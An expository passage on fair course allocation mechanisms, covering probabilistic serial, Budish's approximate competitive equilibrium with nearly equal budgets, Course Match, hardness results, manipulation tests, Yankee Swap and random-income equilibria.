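*Random assignment of indivisible goods under constraints* studies agents who have additive values but can use only certain sets of items together. It judges efficiency only against lotteries over actual allocations, so its negative results don't depend on probability tables that no lottery can carry out.

Suppose two agents rank four items a, b, c, d. Agent 1 can use a alone, b alone, or c and d together, while agent 2 can use anything. Efficiency requires the planner to assign every item. To avoid envy, each agent must get item a half the time and item b half the time. Agent 1 therefore always gets only a or only b, and agent 2 always gets c and d. If agent 1 values all four items almost equally, she envies agent 2, because she could use c and d together.

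Limits such as "at most one item from each category" are easier to handle. These are matroid constraints, which means that an agent can always add an item to her set from any larger set she is allowed to hold. Agent 1's constraint in the last example isn't a matroid constraint, because someone holding item a can't add c or d. With matroid constraints, an efficient and envy-free lottery always exists if there are two agents or if all agents have the same ranking.

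But PS may not find it. Suppose two agents rank five items a, b, c, d, e. Agent 1 can use at most two of a, b, c and e, and agent 2 can use at most one of a, b and c. If each agent always eats her best item that she can still use, they share a and b, and then agent 1 eats c while agent 2 eats d. Agent 2 also gets e, because agent 1 has reached her limit. The solution is to offer one item at a time, so that agent 2 has to wait while agent 1 eats c:

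| | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Expected number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each eats her best usable item | 1/2 of a, 1/2 of b, c | 1/2 of a, 1/2 of b, d, e | 2 and 3 |
| One item offered at a time | 1/2 of a, 1/2 of b, c, 1/2 of d | 1/2 of a, 1/2 of b, 1/2 of d, e | 2.5 and 2.5 |

Items can be offered in a common order only if all agents rank them the same way. When three agents rank the items differently, even one limit, the same for every agent, can rule out every lottery that is both efficient and envy-free. In the paper's example, each agent can use at most one of a, b and c, and the agents rank the items d, a, b, c, e; d, b, e, a, c; and a, d, e, b, c.

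## Artificial money and prices

A planner can give everyone the same amount of artificial money and set a price for each item, instead of deciding who chooses first. Each agent then buys her favorite bundle among those she can afford. The money is worthless outside the mechanism, so she has no reason to save any. If demand for each item does not exceed its supply, and any items left over are free, the result is a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, an idea economists first developed for divisible goods.

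In Ann and Bob's earlier example, prices can do the work of a draft. Each takes two of four courses and has a budget of 1:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ann | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Value to Bob | 4 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Price | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Ann's favorite pair is {a,b}, but it costs 1.4. Her best affordable pair is {a,c}, and Bob's is {b,d}. Each gets a value of 13, as in the draft.

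Nobody envies anyone in such an equilibrium, because everyone could have bought anyone else's bundle. The allocation is also Pareto efficient. Any bundle an agent prefers to her own costs more than her budget, so an allocation that helped someone and hurt nobody would cost more than the total price of all the items.

### Why budgets must differ slightly

With indivisible items, such an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two agents, each with a budget of 1, want the same item. If it costs 1 or less, both try to buy it, and if it costs more, neither can afford it.

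In *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, Budish (2011) proposed making the budgets slightly unequal, between 1 and 1 + β, where β can be as small as the planner likes. If one agent has 1.01 and the other has 1, only the first can afford the prize at a price of 1.005.

When agents buy several items, a slightly larger budget buys only a slightly better bundle, so the result can differ from a serial dictatorship in which the richer agent goes first. Suppose X and Y both rank the pairs of four items, from best to worst, as {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d}, {b,c}, {b,d}, {c,d}. X has a budget of 1.01 and Y has a budget of 1, and the prices of a, b, c and d are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.105. X buys {a,d} for 1.005, which Y can't afford, and Y buys {b,c} for 1. In a serial dictatorship, X would take {a,b} and leave {c,d} for Y.

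Unequal budgets don't solve every case. In the earlier example with three agents and one copy each of a, b and c, agent 1 wants only {a,b}, agent 2 only {b,c} and agent 3 only {a,c}. At most one of them can get her pair. If agent 1 gets hers, c stays unsold, so it must be free. Agent 2 must then be unable to afford b, and agent 3 unable to afford a, so a and b each cost more than 1 and agent 1 can't afford both.

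### How far the market can be from clearing

Budish therefore allows demand to differ slightly from supply. For each item with a positive price, we take the difference between the number of copies agents want and the number available. For free items, we count only excess demand. The clearing error is the square root of the sum of the squares of these differences.

Budish proved that, whatever the agents' preferences and however small β is, some prices and budgets keep the clearing error at or below

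√(σm)/2, where σ = min(2K, m).

Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, state the bound in this form, where K is the largest number of items an agent may take and m is the number of different items, each of which may have many copies.

In the three-agent example, the bound is √9/2 = 1.5. If agent 1 has a budget of 1.01, the other two have budgets of 1, and each item costs 0.503, then only agent 1 can afford a pair. Item c remains unsold at a positive price, so the error is 1.

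If students take up to five of 50 courses, σ is 10 and the error is at most √500/2, or about 11.2. The market could be off by one place in every course, for an error of about 7.1, or by 11 places in a single course. At worst, the differences across all courses add up to 75 places. That is 3% of all places if 500 students take five courses each, but only 0.3% if there are 5,000 students, because the bound doesn't depend on the number of students.

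The bound is nearly useless for dormitory rooms, where each item is unique. If ten agents each want five of 50 unique items, the error would stay within the bound even if every item went unsold.

### What nearly equal budgets guarantee

If budgets are close enough, the allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1). Suppose all budgets are between 1 and 1 + β, and Ann envies Bob. The most expensive of Bob's K items accounts for at least 1/K of what he spent. Without it, his bundle costs at most (1 + β)(K − 1)/K, which is no more than Ann's budget if β is at most 1/(K − 1). She could have bought the rest of his bundle, so she must like her own at least as much. With five courses each, EF1 holds if budgets differ by at most 25%.

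In a draft, EF1 (envy-freeness up to one item) requires additive values and honest picks, but the argument from prices establishes it for any preferences. EF1 means less when items are complements, though. If Bob has a lecture course and its lab, removing the lab may end Ann's envy only because the lecture course is useless without it.

The second guarantee is that each agent gets at least a slightly weaker version of her maximin share, based on dividing the items into n + 1 bundles instead of n. In the simplest case, the market clears exactly, so the items together cost no more than the total budget, which is at most n(1 + β). The cheapest of the n + 1 bundles then costs at most n(1 + β)/(n + 1), which the agent can afford if β is at most 1/n.

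With two agents and additive values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the best division into three bundles puts the items worth 2 and 1 together, so this guarantee is worth 3. The ordinary maximin share, based on two bundles, is worth 5.

### Why it becomes random serial dictatorship with one item each

When each agent gets only one item, she can't spend leftover money on another. Even the smallest difference in budgets then decides which of two agents gets an item they both want. The richest agent can always buy her favorite item, the second richest can buy her favorite of the rest, and so on. Each item's price can equal the budget of the agent who buys it.

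Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025) point out in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* that the mechanism is the same as RSD if the planner draws the budgets at random, because every order of the agents is then equally likely. It is therefore as inefficient as RSD in the four-agent example from the first section.

Nguyen and colleagues also give an example of inefficiency with larger bundles. Two agents each want 100 units of a good, but only 20 units exist. Budish's error bound rules out giving either agent 100 units, so both get nothing. A lottery that gives each agent 100 units with probability 1/10 would use 20 units on average. This is a weak objection, because whenever an agent wins the lottery, the allocation exceeds the supply by at least 80 units.

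### Finding the prices

Budish's proof shows that suitable prices exist but not how to find them. *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2018) proves that finding them is PPAD-complete if budgets must be sufficiently close together. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, usually because of a fixed-point theorem. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and the best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game.

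The proof builds logic circuits out of courses. Suppose 100 students want courses x and y, but only as a pair. Course y has 50 places, and at most 25 other students want it. If x and y together cost more than anyone's budget, at least 25 places in y stay empty. If they cost less than 1, all 100 students can afford the pair, and y has at least 50 students too many. When the permitted error is smaller than 25, the price of y must therefore be about 1 minus the price of x, which makes y a NOT gate. Other groups of students act as other gates, so finding the prices means finding consistent values for the whole circuit.

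Doing better than Budish's bound is also hard. Othman and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to tell a market with an exact equilibrium from one in which every approximate equilibrium has an error close to the bound. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein showed in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) that the problem remains PPAD-complete if the planner wants a small error and nearly equal budgets, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Their result depends on an unproven conjecture.

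These results concern the worst cases, and real course markets have turned out to be much easier. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017), in *Course Match*, describe the system they built for the Wharton School, a business school with about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses per semester. It works in three stages:

1. A computer searches for prices with a small clearing error, solving billions of optimization problems along the way.
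2. It raises prices until no course has too many students, because classrooms can't hold more.
3. Students take turns receiving extra money, which they can spend on the remaining places.

Budish and the system's other designers report that student surveys showed large gains in satisfaction and perceived fairness. But the third stage partly brings back the advantage of going first, since a student who goes early may be able to add an excellent course.

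Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, found a much faster method that has made the last two stages unnecessary so far. It starts with all prices at zero and nearly equal random budgets, then repeats two steps:

1. Adjust the budgets slightly to bring demand as close as possible to supply. A program lists the few schedules that each student might buy with a slightly larger or smaller budget and picks one schedule per student.
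2. If the market still doesn't clear, raise the price of every course that too many students want and lower the price of every course that too few want.

Suppose 51 students want a course with 50 places. Raising its price might drive away several of them at once, but lowering one student's budget by half a percent may drive away only that student.

In one test, this method cleared the market exactly in less than a minute, while the previous commercial software had not finished after four hours. The method found an exact solution for every real problem the researchers tried, even though an exact solution is not guaranteed to exist. The largest problems took less than an hour on a laptop. Previously, solving a course allocation problem took about a day on many powerful servers.

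Changing one price at a time, which earlier work had recommended, unexpectedly slowed the search. Changing all prices together sometimes increases the error for a while, but this helps the search escape dead ends.

### Can students gain by lying?

In a large market, one student has almost no influence on prices. If she takes them as given, she should report honestly, because the mechanism buys her the best schedule she can afford. Strategyproofness in the large is based on this idea. It requires that the most an agent can expect to gain by lying shrinks to zero as the number of agents grows, provided she knows only how likely the others are to submit each report and every report has positive probability.

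The formal guarantee has little relevance to real schools, since it requires far more students than there are possible rankings of schedules. With fifty courses, there are 2,118,760 possible five-course schedules, and the number of ways to rank them has more than 12 million digits.

Budish and colleagues therefore used their fast method to search for profitable lies. A program raised or lowered the value a student reported for one course at a time, kept any change that helped, and then tested promising lies on up to 200 new random draws. The table shows how many successful lies it found, and the average gain, when students knew everyone else's reports but not the random budgets:

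| School | Budgets adjusted freely | With a basic envy rule | With a stricter envy rule | Harvard draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small business school, 150 students | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| Ivy League business school, 500 students | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5%) |
| Another business school, 500 students | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |

The basic rule is that no student may envy another who started with a smaller budget. This rule is enough for strategyproofness in the large, but the program still found a simple way to manipulate the mechanism. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last place in a popular computing course. Alice prefers independent research, which is free and has unlimited places, but she would like to take both. Bob's second choice is a cheap course that is exactly full.

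If Bob misses the computing course, he overfills the cheap one, so the mechanism gives him the larger budget even if Alice started with more. This doesn't violate the rule, because Alice prefers her research to the computing course alone. But if she claims to value the research less, she appears to envy Bob, and the mechanism can no longer give him the larger budget when she started with more. She gets the research either way, since it is free.

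The stricter rule compares Alice's schedule with the best one she could make from Bob's courses and all the free ones, so she counts as envious whether or not she lies. With this rule, the program found almost no successful lies.

The test treats students' submitted preferences as their true ones and considers only simple lies. It also doesn't cover Budish's original version, in which budgets are purely random, because computing its results was too slow. Budish and Othman are founding directors of a company that sells the technology.

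### Can students say what they want?

A draft needs only a ranking of courses, but a student with a budget may have to choose between {a,d} and {b,c}, and ranking the courses a, b, c, d doesn't show which pair she prefers. In Course Match, students therefore give each course a value from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract up to 200 for any pair. A student who wants a lecture course only with its lab can value each at 0 and add 100 for the pair. Students can't directly describe a benefit that requires three courses.

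Budish and Kessler (2022), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested the mechanism in a laboratory with Wharton students. Students were happier with it on average than with Wharton's existing auction and considered it fairer. It also produced less envy. The results helped persuade Wharton to adopt it.

However, students used only a small part of the reporting system. According to Soumalias and colleagues' account of the experiment, students on average gave values to only about half of the 25 courses and adjusted the values of 1.08 of the 300 possible pairs. The median student adjusted none. About 16% of students would have preferred a different schedule, with a median difference in value of 13%. Budish and Kessler found that students had more trouble reporting how much they valued courses than which ones they preferred.

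Soumalias and colleagues proposed correcting these errors with machine learning. After a student enters her values, a neural network estimates what every schedule is worth to her. She then reports which of two schedules she prefers, and the system updates the network in less than a second and selects another question. Students can answer as many questions as they like, or none.

Once the system has a student's ranking of seven schedules, it needs only three questions to place an eighth. The student first compares the new schedule with the middle one, which rules out half of the possible positions, and each later question halves the positions that remain. The three answers determine how the new schedule compares with all seven old ones.

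In simulations, asking each student ten questions raised average utility by 7% to 11% and the utility of the worst-off student by 17% to 29%. The researchers set the frequency and size of reporting errors to match Budish and Kessler's experiment. Real students might also answer some of the questions incorrectly.

### An alternative that asks for less

*Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* argues that Course Match demands too much of most undergraduates, noting that Wharton encourages students to study a 12-page manual. It also objects that equal budgets ignore students who need a particular course to graduate. A planner can partly solve this by giving those students larger budgets, and some schools already give senior students a bonus.

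The study collected ratings of 96 course sections from computer science students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 700 of whom gave usable answers. The researchers added simulated students to reach the department's actual size of 2,308 and converted the ratings into lists of courses that each student did or didn't want. They then compared three mechanisms at full scale:

| Mechanism | Students who get no course they want |
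|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship by seniority | about 110 |
| Draft | about 40 |
| Yankee Swap | 0 |

Under Yankee Swap, the student who has so far received the fewest courses she wants picks next. She can take a place from another student if that student can replace it, possibly by taking a place from a third. If students care only about how many of the courses they want they receive, and courses aren't complements, the mechanism fills as many wanted places as possible and is strategyproof. The dictatorship theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that students can rank courses in detail.

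Because of this simplicity, a student's favorite course and her tenth choice may count the same, so the comparison can't detect callousness. The study also couldn't test Course Match, because no public version exists.

### Random budgets and a single list of prices

Budish's mechanism computes new prices each time it draws the budgets, while Nguyen and colleagues use the same prices for every draw. In their competitive equilibrium from random incomes, or CERI, each agent has a range of possible budgets with known probabilities, and the planner sets prices so that average demand equals supply.

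In the earlier example of two agents who want a single prize, each agent can be given a budget drawn uniformly between 1 and 1.1. At a price of 1.05, each can afford the prize half the time, so they demand one prize on average. The planner then correlates the two draws so that one budget is above 1.05 whenever the other is below.

Suitable prices always exist if budgets vary continuously. A small price change then only slightly changes an agent's chance of affording a bundle, so average demand never jumps, and a fixed-point theorem applies.

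In the example with three agents who want overlapping pairs, each item can cost 0.525. Each agent can then afford her pair half the time, and together they demand an average of one copy of each item. As shown earlier, no lottery over actual allocations delivers these chances without extra copies. But the theorem behind Bundled Probabilistic Serial also applies, so the planner never has to exceed the supply of any item by more than K − 1.

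If students take up to five courses, no course gets more than four extra students, while Budish's bound allows up to 11 in one course. The new bound doesn't limit how many places stay empty. Limiting both doubles the bound, so a course could have up to eight extra students or eight empty places.

### Why prices give every ordinally efficient lottery

Nguyen and colleagues proved that a table of bundle probabilities is ordinally efficient if and only if CERI produces it for some choice of random budgets.

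One direction follows from what agents can afford. If an agent has any chance of getting a bundle, every bundle she prefers must cost more, or she would have bought that one instead. A table that was better for some agents and worse for none would therefore shift probability toward more expensive bundles and raise the average total cost. But agents already use the full supply of every item with a positive price, so this average can't rise.

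For the other direction, we look for prices at which any bundle an agent prefers to one she might get costs at least 1 more. By a standard result on linear inequalities, either such prices exist or agents can shift probability toward bundles they prefer without using more of any scarce item. Ordinal efficiency rules out such a shift, so the prices exist. The planner can then draw one of each agent's possible bundles, with its probability in the table, and set her budget equal to its price.

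This also explains what is wrong with RSD in the four-agent example. Agent 1 prefers a to b but sometimes gets b, so a must cost more than b. Agent 3 prefers b to a but sometimes gets a, so b must cost more than a. No single list of prices can meet both conditions. The PS table avoids this conflict. If a and b cost 1/2, c and d are free, and budgets are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, agents 1 and 2 each buy a with probability 1/2 and otherwise take c.

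### Choosing the range of budgets

When agents want several items each, the planner's choice of budgets determines whether one agent gets everything or the agents share. Suppose two agents both like {a,b} best, but agent 1 prefers a to b and agent 2 prefers b to a. Both items cost 1. If a coin toss gives one agent a budget of 2 and the other 0, the agent with 2 buys both items. If each agent always has a budget of 1, agent 1 buys a and agent 2 buys b. Both results are ordinally efficient, but eating bundles always gives each agent some chance of getting both items, so it cannot produce the second result.

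A narrow range of budgets can therefore avoid callousness. Suppose all budgets are just above 1 in the earlier example, where ten popular courses each have room for 30% of the students. Each popular course can then cost 1/3 and the other courses nothing, and every student buys her three favorites, as in a draft.

This calculation, which is not in the paper, also shows a drawback. Suppose one student can use the ten popular courses only as a complete set. The set costs 10/3, so she can never afford it, but RSD would give her a 30% chance of it.

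If all agents have the same budget distribution, no agent envies another's lottery, because at every possible budget she gets her favorite of the bundles that either of them could afford. If the largest possible budget is at most K/(K − 1) times the smallest, every allocation the planner draws is EF1, by the same argument as for Budish's mechanism. Giving all agents the same distribution over a narrow enough range of budgets satisfies both conditions.

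### A stronger promise of honesty

CERI with identical budget distributions is strategyproof in the large, which means only that each agent's expected gain from lying becomes small as the market grows. Every agent might still gain slightly by lying. Nguyen and colleagues define a stronger property, uniform strategyproofness. It requires that, as the market grows, the probability that honesty is best for all agents at once, whatever anyone reports, approaches 1. This probability comes from the mechanism's random choices, not from assumptions about what agents want.

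The mechanism makes prices less sensitive to individual reports. It counts how many agents submit each ranking of bundles and rounds each count up to a point on a grid with a random starting position. It then computes prices from the rounded counts, so one agent can affect prices only if her report pushes a count past a grid point.

With a million agents and ten possible rankings, the grid points are 10,000 apart. The chance that any of the ten counts is close enough to a grid point for one agent to change its rounded value is at most 0.3%. But the counts average 100,000, and rounding can add almost 10,000 imaginary agents to each, so prices may be a little too high and leave some places empty.

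The loss becomes small only in enormous markets. With τ possible rankings, the grid points are τ√n apart, which is less than the average number of agents per ranking only if n is greater than τ⁴. If agents can rank the six pairs of four courses in all 720 ways, the market needs more than about 270 billion agents.

The proof also seems to need a small repair. It assumes that every count differs from every grid point by more than one, but the grid always includes zero, so the argument doesn't cover rankings that at most one agent submits. Leaving zero out of the grid would apparently fix this.

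### What each mechanism gives up

Nguyen and colleagues compare their two mechanisms with four others. The last column of this table is not part of their comparison:

| Mechanism | Ordinally efficient | Efficient after the draw | Envy-free lotteries | EF1 after the draw | Strategyproof | Always within supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSD | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Harvard draft | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
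| Budish's nearly equal budgets | no | for adjusted supply | no | yes | in the large | no |
| Bundled Probabilistic Serial | yes | for adjusted supply | yes | no | in the large | no |
| CERI, same narrow range of budgets | yes | for adjusted supply | yes | yes | in the large | no |
| CERI with rounded counts | nearly, in large markets | nearly, in large markets | yes | yes | uniformly, in large markets | no |

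The table entry overstates the draft's efficiency. Suppose X and Y both rank four items in the order a, b, c, d and pick honestly in the order X, Y, Y, X. X gets {a, d} and Y gets {b, c}, but each may prefer the other's bundle. The draft's entry for EF1, by contrast, reflects the paper's assumption that agents may have any preferences.

CERI with a narrow range of budgets has the best combination of efficiency and fairness in the table, but it may need extra copies, which makes it unsuitable for unique items such as dormitory rooms. Nguyen and colleagues have not tested it on real preferences, and they leave open how hard it is to compute the prices. Of the mechanisms in the table that use prices, only Budish's has been tested this way, and the 2023 method has so far kept its allocations within supply.
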